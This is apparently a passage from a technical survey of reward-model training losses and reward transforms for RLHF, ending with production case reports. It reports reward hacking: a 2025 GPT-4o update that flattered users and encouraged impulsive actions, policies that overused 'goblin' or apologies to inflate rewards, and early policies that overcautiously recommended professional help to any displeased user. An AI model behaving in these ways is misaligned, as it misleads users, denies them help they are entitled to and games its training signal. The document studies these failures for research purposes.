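Meta's report on its chat models, *Llama 2* (2023), describes a loss that requires wider gaps for stronger preferences. Annotators rated each chosen response as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better than the other. The loss for a pair was

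−log σ(d − m),

where the margin m increases with the rating. The push on the gap is σ(m − d), which is the usual curve moved m units to the right. A single pair therefore reaches a gap of about m + log(ct) instead of log(ct). With m = 3 and 10,000 units of training, that is 12.2 instead of 9.2.

Disagreement between annotators still keeps the gap finite, but makes it too wide. If a share p of the votes favours one response and every vote carries the same margin, the gap settles where

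p σ(m − d) = (1 − p) σ(m + d).

With p = 0.8 and m = 1, this gap is 2.2 instead of 1.4, so the reward model predicts 90% agreement when the true figure is 80%.

The margin made Meta's helpfulness model more accurate, mainly on pairs whose responses clearly differed, but it also pushed scores towards two extremes. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports dropping the margin because the improvement shrank as the preference data grew.

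*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) instead multiplies the loss by the strength of the preference, giving −m log σ(d), where m is 1 for a slight preference, 2 for a clear one and 3 for a strong one. The table compares the losses for a strong preference and shows how strongly each pushes on the gap.

| Reward gap d | Plain loss | Plain push | Margin loss | Margin push | Scaled loss | Scaled push |
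|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.05 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.146 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.27 | 2.127 | 0.88 | 0.940 | 0.81 |
| −3 | 3.049 | 0.95 | 6.002 | 1.00 | 9.146 | 2.86 |

When the preferred response already scores 3 higher than the other, the margin loss has a gradient about ten times as large as the plain loss. The scaled loss has a gradient only three times as large, and most of the increase falls on misranked pairs. Scaling has the same effect as including each strongly preferred pair three times. Tripling the gradient adds only log 3, about 1.1, to a wide gap, but it doesn't limit how wide the gap can grow. The study's best model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench, although its weights had also been extrapolated beyond their trained values, which may have widened the range.

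Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on 6,766 pairs. On RewardBench, the plain and margin losses both scored 91.5 and the scaled loss scored 92.7. When training started from a model that already predicted helpfulness ratings, the plain loss scored 92.7, the margin loss 93.0 and the scaled loss 93.7. The starting model scored 93.0, so only the scaled loss improved on it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the scaled loss is also less affected by annotation errors, which are more common among slight preferences.

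These differences are small, and selection may account for part of them, because the researchers reported the saved version of each model that did best on RewardBench. They also trained policies with DPO versions of the three losses. The adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 were 40.4%, 41.1% and 41.0%, with standard errors of about 1.7 points, so there is no reason here to prefer any of the three.

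### Margins that the model sets itself

Collecting strength ratings costs money, so *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) proposes setting the margin from the reward model's own confidence. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, apply this idea to chatbots that play fictional characters. Their reward model keeps its ability to generate text, and the margin is

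M = text loss of the rejected response − text loss of the preferred response.

The text loss is the negative log-probability that the model assigns to the response. If the model gives the preferred response a higher probability, M is positive and a wider reward gap is needed to reach the same preference loss. If it gives the rejected response a higher probability, M is negative and a narrower gap is enough. At M = −3, for example, the gradient on a tied pair's gap is 0.05 instead of 0.5. This limits the harm from wrong labels, but it also weakens the effect of correct labels that favor the response the language model considers less likely.

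The printed formula sums the text loss over all tokens, so a long rejected response tends to get a wide margin whatever its quality. Averaging over tokens would reduce this effect. Fang and colleagues report a 13% improvement over the plain Bradley–Terry loss in ranking role-play responses. Their full method also adds unlabelled pairs filtered by an earlier reward model, some of them rewritten by other language models, so the margin may account for only part of the gain. Like a fixed margin, M doesn't cap the reward gap.

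### The finite target under label smoothing

Label smoothing does cap it. The loss treats every recorded choice as if it had a probability ε of being wrong, which amounts to a soft label of 1 − ε for every pair. The push on the gap is then 1 − ε − σ(d), which reaches zero at

d* = log((1 − ε)/ε).

The target is 2.2 at ε = 0.1 and 4.6 at ε = 0.01.

Smoothing also shrinks gaps that are already finite because annotators disagree. If 80% of annotators prefer a response and ε is 0.1, the smoothed share is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and the gap settles at 1.0 instead of the correct 1.4. Iterative Data Smoothing is meant to avoid this by softening labels more for rarely compared responses.

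The target applies only to pairs in the training data, so it doesn't limit the scores of responses that an optimised policy produces. Suppose a linear head produces a gap of 2.2 because one response has slightly more of some feature, such as confident wording. If a policy learns to write responses with five times that difference, the gap becomes 11.

### Scores with a fixed range

A reward model with a fixed scale does limit scores on new responses. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability for each rating on a finite scale. The predicted probability that the preferred response wins is the chance that a rating drawn from its distribution exceeds one drawn from the rejected response's distribution:

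P = Σ p_w(k) × P(rejected rating < k),

where the sum runs over all ratings k. The gap between the two average ratings can't exceed the width of the scale.

The pressure on preferred responses towards the top rating, and on rejected ones towards the bottom, is weaker than the paper suggests when it describes it as steady. Moving probability from rating k to rating k + 1 for the preferred response raises P only in proportion to the chance that the rejected response has rating k. The pressure stops once the two distributions no longer overlap, even if they are only one rating apart.

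However, the network's outputs can still grow without limit. The ratings' probabilities come from a softmax over these outputs, and they reach exactly 0 or 1 only if the outputs become infinite. On separable data, the loss therefore still has no minimum at any finite weights, although the ratings stay bounded.

A 32-billion-parameter version averaged 74.2 across four benchmarks, compared with 68.6 for a 27-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model. The two had different base models, and the Bradley–Terry model scored higher on two of the four benchmarks, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of bounding the scores.

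### Preserving the ability to generate text

Changing the hidden states can improve a reward model without setting a target for the gap. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, keep the language model's original output head next to the reward head. Both heads use the same hidden states, and training minimises

(1 − α) × pairwise loss + α × text-generation loss.

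In the default version, the text-generation loss falls as the model assigns a higher probability to preferred responses. The loss is meant to preserve features the network learned in pretraining. Earlier research found that training through a new reward head, which starts with random weights, can distort those features. Freezing the network entirely would also preserve them, but it lowered accuracy on held-out pairs from 72.1% to 63.8%.

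Yang and colleagues motivate the loss with an adversary similar to the one in Liu and colleagues' pessimistic method. Their derivation requires the reward and the policy to determine each other, but the practical version drops this requirement and trains two separate heads. The practical version also does not limit the reward gap, because larger head weights can widen the gaps on separable data even if the text-generation loss keeps the hidden states fixed.

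They compared this method with margins and label smoothing on the same data. The table gives average RewardBench scores.

| Base model and number of pairs | Plain loss | Margin | Label smoothing | Text-generation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | 68.2 | 70.2 | 70.6 | 71.5 |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 | 76.3 | 74.5 | 76.3 | 79.5 |
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | 64.5 | 66.1 | 61.1 | 69.5 |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 | 68.2 | 62.8 | 72.1 | 78.3 |

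The margin helped the smaller model and hurt the larger one. Label smoothing helped in two cases, hurt in one and made no difference in the fourth. The text-generation loss helped every time, but its advantage was smallest with the smaller model and the larger dataset. Much of the variation comes from reasoning pairs. For the larger model and smaller dataset, reasoning accuracy was 43.6% with a margin, 57.9% with the plain loss, 79.7% with smoothing and 82.5% with the text-generation loss.

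Yang and colleagues also trained proxies on 20,000 pairs labelled by a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. When 7-billion-parameter proxies chose the best of up to 405 responses, the average gold reward rose by about 1.5 with the text-generation loss and 0.5 with the plain loss. During reinforcement learning, the gold reward kept rising with their method but soon fell with the baselines. When a quarter of the labels were flipped, the gold reward with their method still peaked above 1.0 and didn't decline much afterwards.

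### Adding ratings for several attributes

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, got less favourable results with the same method. In a similar reinforcement learning experiment, the gold reward rose quickly, then declined. With the smaller base model, the gold reward also fell in best-of-n when the policy's prompts came from a different source than the reward model's training data. They argue that the pairwise and text-generation losses conflict, which makes the results sensitive to α.

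One approach gives the reward model a second head that predicts ratings for attributes such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. Training minimises the pairwise loss of the first head plus the squared error of the second. The squared error has a finite target, the annotated rating, but it applies only to the second head, so the first can still produce ever wider gaps. But because the heads share hidden states, training on the ratings makes the network preserve distinctions that the pairwise labels alone might not require.

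With the smaller base model, this raised the pairwise head's average on RewardBench from 68.2 to 72.8 with 400,000 pairs and from 64.2 to 71.0 with 40,000. The gold reward also kept rising in reinforcement learning and best-of-n. Scoring with the pairwise head alone worked about as well as averaging the two heads, which suggests that the benefit came through the shared hidden states. In one best-of-n experiment, averaging the scores of two separately trained reward models did worse than using the pairwise model alone.

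In the RewardBench results, the joint model had additional training data, including 240,000 rated responses in the larger setting. The comparison with the plain loss therefore doesn't separate the benefit of joint training from that of the extra ratings.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues also prove that the average predicted attribute rating r_m and the pairwise score r_s satisfy

r_m ≥ c r_s − ε

for every response, with constants c and ε. They conclude that a high pairwise score guarantees a respectable average rating. But the theorem assumes bounded hidden states, so with fixed heads both scores are bounded as well. Some large enough ε then satisfies the inequality for any c, and the guarantee is only useful if ε is small.

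### Why a concave transform weakens the incentive to exploit one score

Developers can also leave the reward model alone and transform its scores before training the policy. A limit imposed here covers every response that the policy produces. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive such a transform by defining a good response as one that people would prefer to a chosen reference response. If the reference scores r_ref, the Bradley–Terry model gives

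P(good) = σ(r − r_ref).

Their goal is a policy whose probabilities are proportional to π₀ × P(good)^(1/β), so that it favours responses likely to be good. The optimal policy under a KL penalty is proportional to π₀ × exp(u/β), where u is the reward used in training. The two match when

u = log P(good) = log σ(r − r_ref).

This function never exceeds zero and is concave, meaning its slope falls as the score rises. Its slope at x = r − r_ref is σ(−x), the same formula as a pair's error weight. The table compares the function with the plain sigmoid σ(x), which *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses as the reward.

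| Score above reference, x | Slope of raw score | Slope of log σ(x) | Slope of σ(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

Suppose a policy can either raise its score on one prompt from 4 to 8 or raise its score on another from −2 to 0. With raw scores, the first change adds 4 to the reward and the second adds 2. After the log-sigmoid transform, they add 0.02 and 1.43, so the policy gains more by improving a poor response than by raising an already high score.

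The same limit also shrinks the gap when the reward model wrongly favours a response. In the earlier example, a bad response that started at 1% and scored 8 above the rest reached 97% at β = 1. If the reference has the same score as the other responses, the transform reduces this to 2%, because a response can gain at most log 2 over the reference. But bounding the reward makes the KL penalty effective again only if β suits the new scale. Developers may lower β to compensate for the smaller rewards, as Wang, Nagpal and colleagues did to reach the same KL divergence. At β = 0.1, the bad response would reach 91% even with the transform.

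The log-sigmoid is almost linear far below the reference, so training still strongly rewards improving poor responses. The sigmoid is concave only above the reference and nearly flat far below it, so improving very poor responses earns little. Fu and colleagues use responses from the starting policy as references, so most scores begin near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest.

Neither transform corrects a ranking error when every response to a prompt has the same reference. With several reward models, however, the order can change. Suppose one response has a 90% chance of being good on each of two qualities, and another has a 45% chance on one and a 99% chance on the other. Their raw scores above the references have the same sum, but the sum of the transformed scores favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8 at β = 1. The transformed sum is the log-probability of being good on both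 qualities, if people judge the two independently.

### What the transforms did in training

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues trained policies for helpfulness and harmlessness, using reward models with 220 million parameters. The reference was an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting policy's scores on each prompt for helpfulness, and the score of a stock refusal for harmlessness. They varied the KL coefficient and compared policies at similar KL divergences from the starting policy. The transformed reward gave higher win rates than the untransformed one at every divergence, whether the judge was a larger reward model or a prompted language model.

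The transformed reward also led to fewer helpful answers written as lists and fewer harmless answers that only told the user to consult a professional. Subtracting the reference without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected, because the reference is constant for each prompt. Applying the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of zero gave worse results than the raw scores, because a score of zero doesn't mean the same thing for every prompt.

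Fu and colleagues compared several ways of handling one reward model's scores. They trained a 2-billion-parameter policy with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, for one pass over about 33,000 prompts. A language model judged the final policies against the starting policy on AlpacaEval 2.0, so a 50% win rate means no improvement.

| Treatment of the scores | Length-adjusted win rate |
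|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Standardise by the running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Clip to within one standard deviation of the mean | 0.0% |
| Rescale by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Log-sigmoid, 85th-percentile reference | 47.6% |
| Sigmoid, references from the starting policy | 70.8% |

Standardising, which only shifts and rescales the scores, failed completely. Clipping caps the reward but also failed, possibly because the cap rises with the mean as the policy's scores increase. A limit may need a fixed reference point, such as the starting policy's responses, to stop training from pushing the scores ever higher. But this can't be the whole explanation, because rescaling by minimum and maximum worked well without a fixed reference point.

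The untreated baseline was also easy to beat because its KL coefficient was only 0.005. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds 0.25, so applying it to the reward with the same coefficient makes the KL penalty at least four times as strong relative to the reward. Fu and colleagues found that raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 on raw scores also reduced reward hacking. Some of the sigmoid's advantage may therefore come from simply shrinking the reward. Comparing policies at similar KL divergences, as Wang, Nagpal and colleagues did, largely avoids this problem.

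Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid hardly improves the best policy reached during a run. It mainly keeps quality high for longer, which gives developers more time to stop training. On another dataset, win rates collapsed for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy and an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy trained without the sigmoid, while training with it stayed stable. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy improved gradually with or without the sigmoid.

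They attribute the stability mainly to PPO's critic, a second network that learns to predict future reward. Very large rewards make its predictions unstable, which makes the policy's updates too large. The sigmoid helped less with GRPO, which has no critic, as this explanation predicts. Their theorem adds little support. It limits the variance of the critic's targets to 1/(1 − γ)², where γ discounts later rewards, and this limit is one million at their setting of γ = 0.999. A direct calculation is more informative, because it shows that a reward between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25.

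### The cost of flattening differences at the top

A bounded reward can also hide real improvements. Suppose two responses beat the reference with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999. With raw scores and β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the second over the first by 10. After the log-sigmoid transform, it multiplies them by only 1.01. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues consider this an advantage because a learned reward model probably can't distinguish such responses reliably, but if the model can, the transform discards useful information.

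Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show why small differences can slow learning. They study reward variance, the variance of the scores a reward model gives to the policy's own responses. For two independently sampled responses to the same prompt,

variance = ½ × average of (reward gap)².

When nearly all of a policy's likely responses get similar scores, the gradient of its objective is small. Razin and colleagues prove that it also stays small for some time, because the higher derivatives shrink with it. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

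(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

This holds for both the gold reward and the proxy, however accurately the reward model ranks responses. A second theorem covers policies with a separate adjustable logit for each response. It shows that training on a perfectly accurate reward model can raise the gold reward arbitrarily more slowly than training on a very inaccurate one. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a proxy with higher variance sometimes gave better results than training on the gold reward.

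The sigmoid can reduce variance sharply once a policy has improved, and the effect is greatest among the best responses. If half the policy's responses score 4 above the reference and half score 6, the raw scores have a variance of 1. The sigmoid reduces this to about 0.00006, which makes the lower bound on training time about 25 times as large. If the scores are −1 and 1 instead, the variance falls only to 0.05 and the bound becomes 2.7 times as large.

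This is compatible with bounded rewards. Razin and colleagues assume that rewards lie between −1 and 1, and they normalise reward models in their experiments so that a difference in scale doesn't count as a difference in variance. The important quantity is how widely the rewards for the policy's likely responses spread within that range.

Fu and colleagues say the slowdown is deliberate, because they find high scores more vulnerable to reward hacking. In their experiments, the point where the reward levelled off was also a useful signal to stop training. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues recommend setting the reference at a good response that the policy can achieve and that the reward model can still score meaningfully. A higher reference preserves more differences between good responses, but also leaves the policy more room to exploit the reward model's errors.

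Standard GRPO can undo the flattening because it divides by the standard deviation of rewards within each group. This restores the learning signal but also removes the protection, which may be another reason the sigmoid made less difference with GRPO.

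## Reports from production systems and single cases

Developers' reports on their released systems cover larger reward models and far more users than most research experiments do. But they have fewer controls, and none of those discussed here shows how reward gaps change during training.

### Why developers train for one pass

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports that OpenAI trained its 6-billion-parameter reward model for only one pass over the data because further passes quickly led to overfitting and clearly worsened the validation loss. Changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference.

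This contrast suggests that the damage came from repeating the data, not from the amount of training. Under the logarithmic law for a single pair, raising the learning rate by 50% adds about 0.4 to a wide gap, and a second pass adds about 0.7. These amounts are similar, but only the second pass repeats the labels. The law assumes plain gradient descent, and InstructGPT's developers used Adam, so these figures are rough.

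Repetition within a pass was also harmful. When the pairs are shuffled, a response ranked against eight others can contribute to eight updates. Batching the pairs by prompt greatly improved validation loss and accuracy, so the repetition had harmed the ranking as well as the gap sizes. For the extra passes, the paper reports only the loss, which can rise while accuracy holds steady.

When OpenAI fine-tuned language models on written demonstrations, the validation loss also worsened after one pass through the data. OpenAI still trained for 16 passes, because reward scores and human ratings kept improving.

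The paper's figures for annotator agreement allow a rough estimate of how wide the reward gaps should have been. Two annotators agreed on about 73% of comparisons. If every pair divided annotators to the same degree, about 84% of them would have favoured the better response, which corresponds to a gap of 1.6. Real pairs vary, so some should have much wider gaps and others almost none.

Before reinforcement learning, OpenAI shifted the scores so that the human demonstrations averaged zero, which leaves the gaps unchanged.

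Training scalar reward models for one pass over the data was still standard practice three years later. *RLBFF* (2025) trained its Bradley–Terry model for one pass, citing earlier findings that such models overfit beyond that, and did the same with its other scalar reward models for a fair comparison. It trained its generative reward models for three passes.

### Anthropic's test of score gaps against human choices

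Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, checked whether a reward model's gaps were the right size. They trained models with up to 52 billion parameters for one pass over comparisons by paid online annotators. They then grouped held-out pairs by reward gap and measured how often the higher-scoring response was the one the annotators had chosen. In a well-calibrated model, this happens for 73% of pairs with a gap of 1.

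Reward models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated. Those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident, meaning their reward gaps were too narrow. After one training pass, these large models showed no sign of inflated gaps on familiar data. The result applies to fairly clear preferences, because Bai and colleagues had discarded comparisons in which the crowdworker expressed only the weakest available preference.

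They used the raw scores as rewards but said there was no good reason to do so. They suggested that it might be better to penalise bad responses more strongly, which is roughly what the log-sigmoid transform later did. The KL coefficient was only 0.001 and the KL divergence usually stayed below 100, so the total penalty was usually less than 0.1. A reward gap of 0.1 predicts a 52.5% preference. They thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

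#### Where the scores stopped matching

The reward model's calibration on held-out pairs did not carry over to optimised policies. A reward gap of one unit corresponds to about 174 points on the Elo scale used in chess. When crowdworkers compared versions of the policy from different stages of training, the later versions gained far fewer Elo points than their reward scores predicted.

Bai and colleagues traced much of the discrepancy to a difference in the conversations. During training, the policy wrote one reply to a conversation that other models had produced, but in the crowdworker test the competing policies wrote every reply. When they scored the crowdworkers' actual conversations, the prediction came considerably closer to the human result.

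They also recalculated the Elo scores using only which response the reward model preferred, not by how much. This made no significant difference. If inflated gaps had been the main problem, ignoring the size of the gaps should have helped. But the test is imperfect because it counts a narrow win as a full win, which can also exaggerate the difference between two policies.

Adding up gaps can cause a further error. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each with a correct reward gap of 2. The Bradley–Terry model then implies that A leads C by 4 and beats it 98% of the time. Bai and colleagues expected the true gap to be smaller, because human preferences need not fit a single scale.

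The reward models also became less accurate at comparing good responses. A model trained on all the data ranked 74% of held-out pairs correctly when the responses came from the earliest policies, 70% when they came from best-of-n selection and 67% when they came from policies trained with reinforcement learning. Good responses tend to have similar scores, and even a perfectly calibrated model ranks only 62% of pairs correctly when their scores differ by 0.5, so the lower accuracy doesn't by itself indicate poor calibration.

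The reward models made some errors with high confidence. On one test question about how US presidential elections work, they strongly preferred a polished explanation with subtle mistakes to a better response that admitted ignorance. Anthropic researchers had written the polished explanation, while the training data contained only responses from language models, so it was unlike anything the reward models had learned from.

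#### Overoptimised caution and fresh data

Earlier policies in the same project had learned to recommend therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had overoptimised harmlessness and underoptimised helpfulness. The policies' harmlessness scores had reached the upper tail of those in the comparison data, while their helpfulness scores remained well within the usual range.

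They traced the problem to how they had collected the data. In conversations designed to provoke harmful behaviour, crowdworkers chose the *more* harmful response, and the conversation continued from that response. The data therefore contained few thoughtful answers to harmful requests, and a stock refusal could score very well. Training the policy on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

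Their broader remedy was to retrain the reward model about once a week on comparisons of responses from the latest policies. To test this, they trained one policy using about 44,000 comparisons of early responses and another using the same number drawn equally from early, selected and newly optimised responses. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. Because the datasets were the same size, the gain came from the kind of responses in them.

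### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to limit the harm and began restoring the previous version the next day.

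OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals, and the weight of each affects the resulting behaviour. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

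A new reward signal can override an old one if its weighted score gap is larger. Suppose the total reward is the main score plus w times a feedback score. On some prompt, the main score is 1 point higher for a candid answer than for a flattering one, while the feedback score is 3 points higher for the flattering answer. The flattering answer then gets the higher total if w is above one third. If the feedback gap were twice as wide, a weight above one sixth would be enough. Gap size could therefore have contributed in OpenAI's case, but OpenAI gives neither the weights nor the score ranges. The new signal also may not have used a pairwise loss, since a thumbs-up rates one response instead of comparing two.

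#### What the tests missed

Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were not explicitly testing for sycophancy, and none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured it. OpenAI released the update based on the user results and later said this was the wrong decision.

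The user trial's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also part of the new reward. If users reward agreeable answers in the moment, both the trial and the reward will favour flattery, and the trial's good result could not reveal this. A gold reward model can share a proxy's bias in the same way.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. It also planned an optional early trial for some updates. These measures make OpenAI more likely to catch a bad policy before release, but they don't correct the reward that produced it. OpenAI addressed the reward in its first statement, where it promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

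### Tracing a habit back to its reward

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's increased use of the word "goblin" to a particular reward. Use of the word rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. By GPT-5.4, it was concentrated in replies to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. These replies made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions, so the word appeared about 78 times as often in them as in other replies.

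OpenAI investigators compared responses to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score responses containing these words higher. This comparison comes close to measuring a reward gap, but OpenAI reported only how often the difference was positive, not how large it was. OpenAI also did not say whether the reward came from a model trained on preference pairs.

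The habit of mentioning goblins spread beyond the Nerdy personality, which had been rewarded for it. Mentions increased by nearly the same proportion in training samples without the Nerdy instructions as in those with them. Some of the model's own responses then entered the data for later fine-tuning, which reinforced the habit. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so its developers had to add an instruction to suppress mentions of goblins in Codex, the company's coding tool.

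#### Auditing a reward model before using it

Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, describe a way to look for such preferences in advance. They train a language model to write grading criteria, which a second model uses to judge pairs of responses. Criteria receive a higher reward when the judge's preference probabilities match those of the reward model. The final criteria are a readable approximation of what the reward model favours.

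Sodhi and colleagues applied this method at OpenAI to two reward models, one trained on the preferences of people who resembled ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies well. The first model favoured responses that sounded confident, accepted the user's premise and gave concrete results, even when those results contained minor inaccuracies. The second put more weight on accuracy and following instructions. They warn that optimising for the first group's preferences could reproduce the kind of sycophancy seen in GPT-4o.

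This suggests that the preference data is a source of the bias, though the two groups also saw different prompts and responses. The criteria only approximate the reward model's preferences. For the first group, the judge using them agreed with the reward model on about 76% of held-out pairs, so they leave many of the reward model's choices unexplained.

In another test, a reward model for web pages preferred a better-looking page with broken buttons. Its training labels came from people who compared pages by appearance, so the model may have learned those labels correctly. Sodhi and colleagues suggest adding a separate reward or test for whether the page works.

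### The reward model that favoured apologies

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, briefly describe a case of reward hacking in research. A reward model learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy then produced apologies persistently, which earned it inflated rewards, and the reinforcement learning run collapsed. They don't name the reward model or say how strongly it favoured apologies.

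At least three faults could produce this outcome:

- Annotators may have preferred apologetic responses, in which case the reward model learned a biased label.
- Apologies may have accompanied something valuable, such as admitting a real mistake, and the reward model may have lacked a feature that distinguished these apologies from empty ones. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe this more generally as compression, in which a reward model gives different behaviours the same score.
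- Annotators may have had a slight, reasonable preference for apologies, which training then widened into an excessive gap.

Measurements could tell these explanations apart. Suppose the reward model scores an apologetic response 4 higher than an otherwise identical one. If 98% of annotators prefer the apology, the gap matches the labels, and the problem is what annotators prefer. If only 55% prefer it, the gap should be 0.2. Scoring the same pairs at several points in training would then show whether the gap started near 0.2 and kept growing or was too wide from early on. To test for a missing feature, researchers could check whether the reward model's hidden states distinguish useful apologies from empty ones.

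The accounts of GPT-4o and the goblins also lack these measurements. They establish that policies exploited their rewards, but they can't show whether unbounded reward gaps were the cause.

Huang and colleagues offer some evidence about features. They sorted responses by hand into hacked and normal ones and compared the policy's hidden states. The average similarity was 0.67 among hacked responses and 0.75 among normal ones, but only 0.45 between the two groups, so the policy represented the two kinds of response differently. This doesn't show that the reward model did too, or that its scoring head used the difference.

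#### Updating the reward model during reinforcement learning

The proposed remedy, R2M, gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states and updates its scoring layers after each round of policy training. The rest of the reward model stays frozen, so the updates take much less compute than full retraining.

For each prompt, R2M treats the response with the highest reward score as preferred and the one with the lowest as rejected, then applies the pairwise logistic loss. It collects no new human judgements, so if the reward model already favours an empty apology over a better response, the label is wrong and the update tends to widen the gap between them. Anthropic's weekly retraining could correct such a mistake because crowdworkers supplied the new labels.

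A second term in the loss is meant to widen the differences between responses to the same prompt. It standardises the scores before comparing them, so only their relative spacing matters, and multiplying every gap by 10 leaves the term unchanged. The term is lowest when one response scores far above the rest, which are all tied. It therefore encourages uneven gaps instead of a larger overall scale.

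Even so, the method raised accuracy on human-labelled test pairs from 72.3% with the original reward model to 77.4% with a Qwen policy and 78.6% with a Llama policy. It also raised the Llama policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 28.4% to 34.5%. When random noise replaced the policy's hidden states, the win rate fell to 25.4%, so the benefit depended on information from the policy and not just on further updates.
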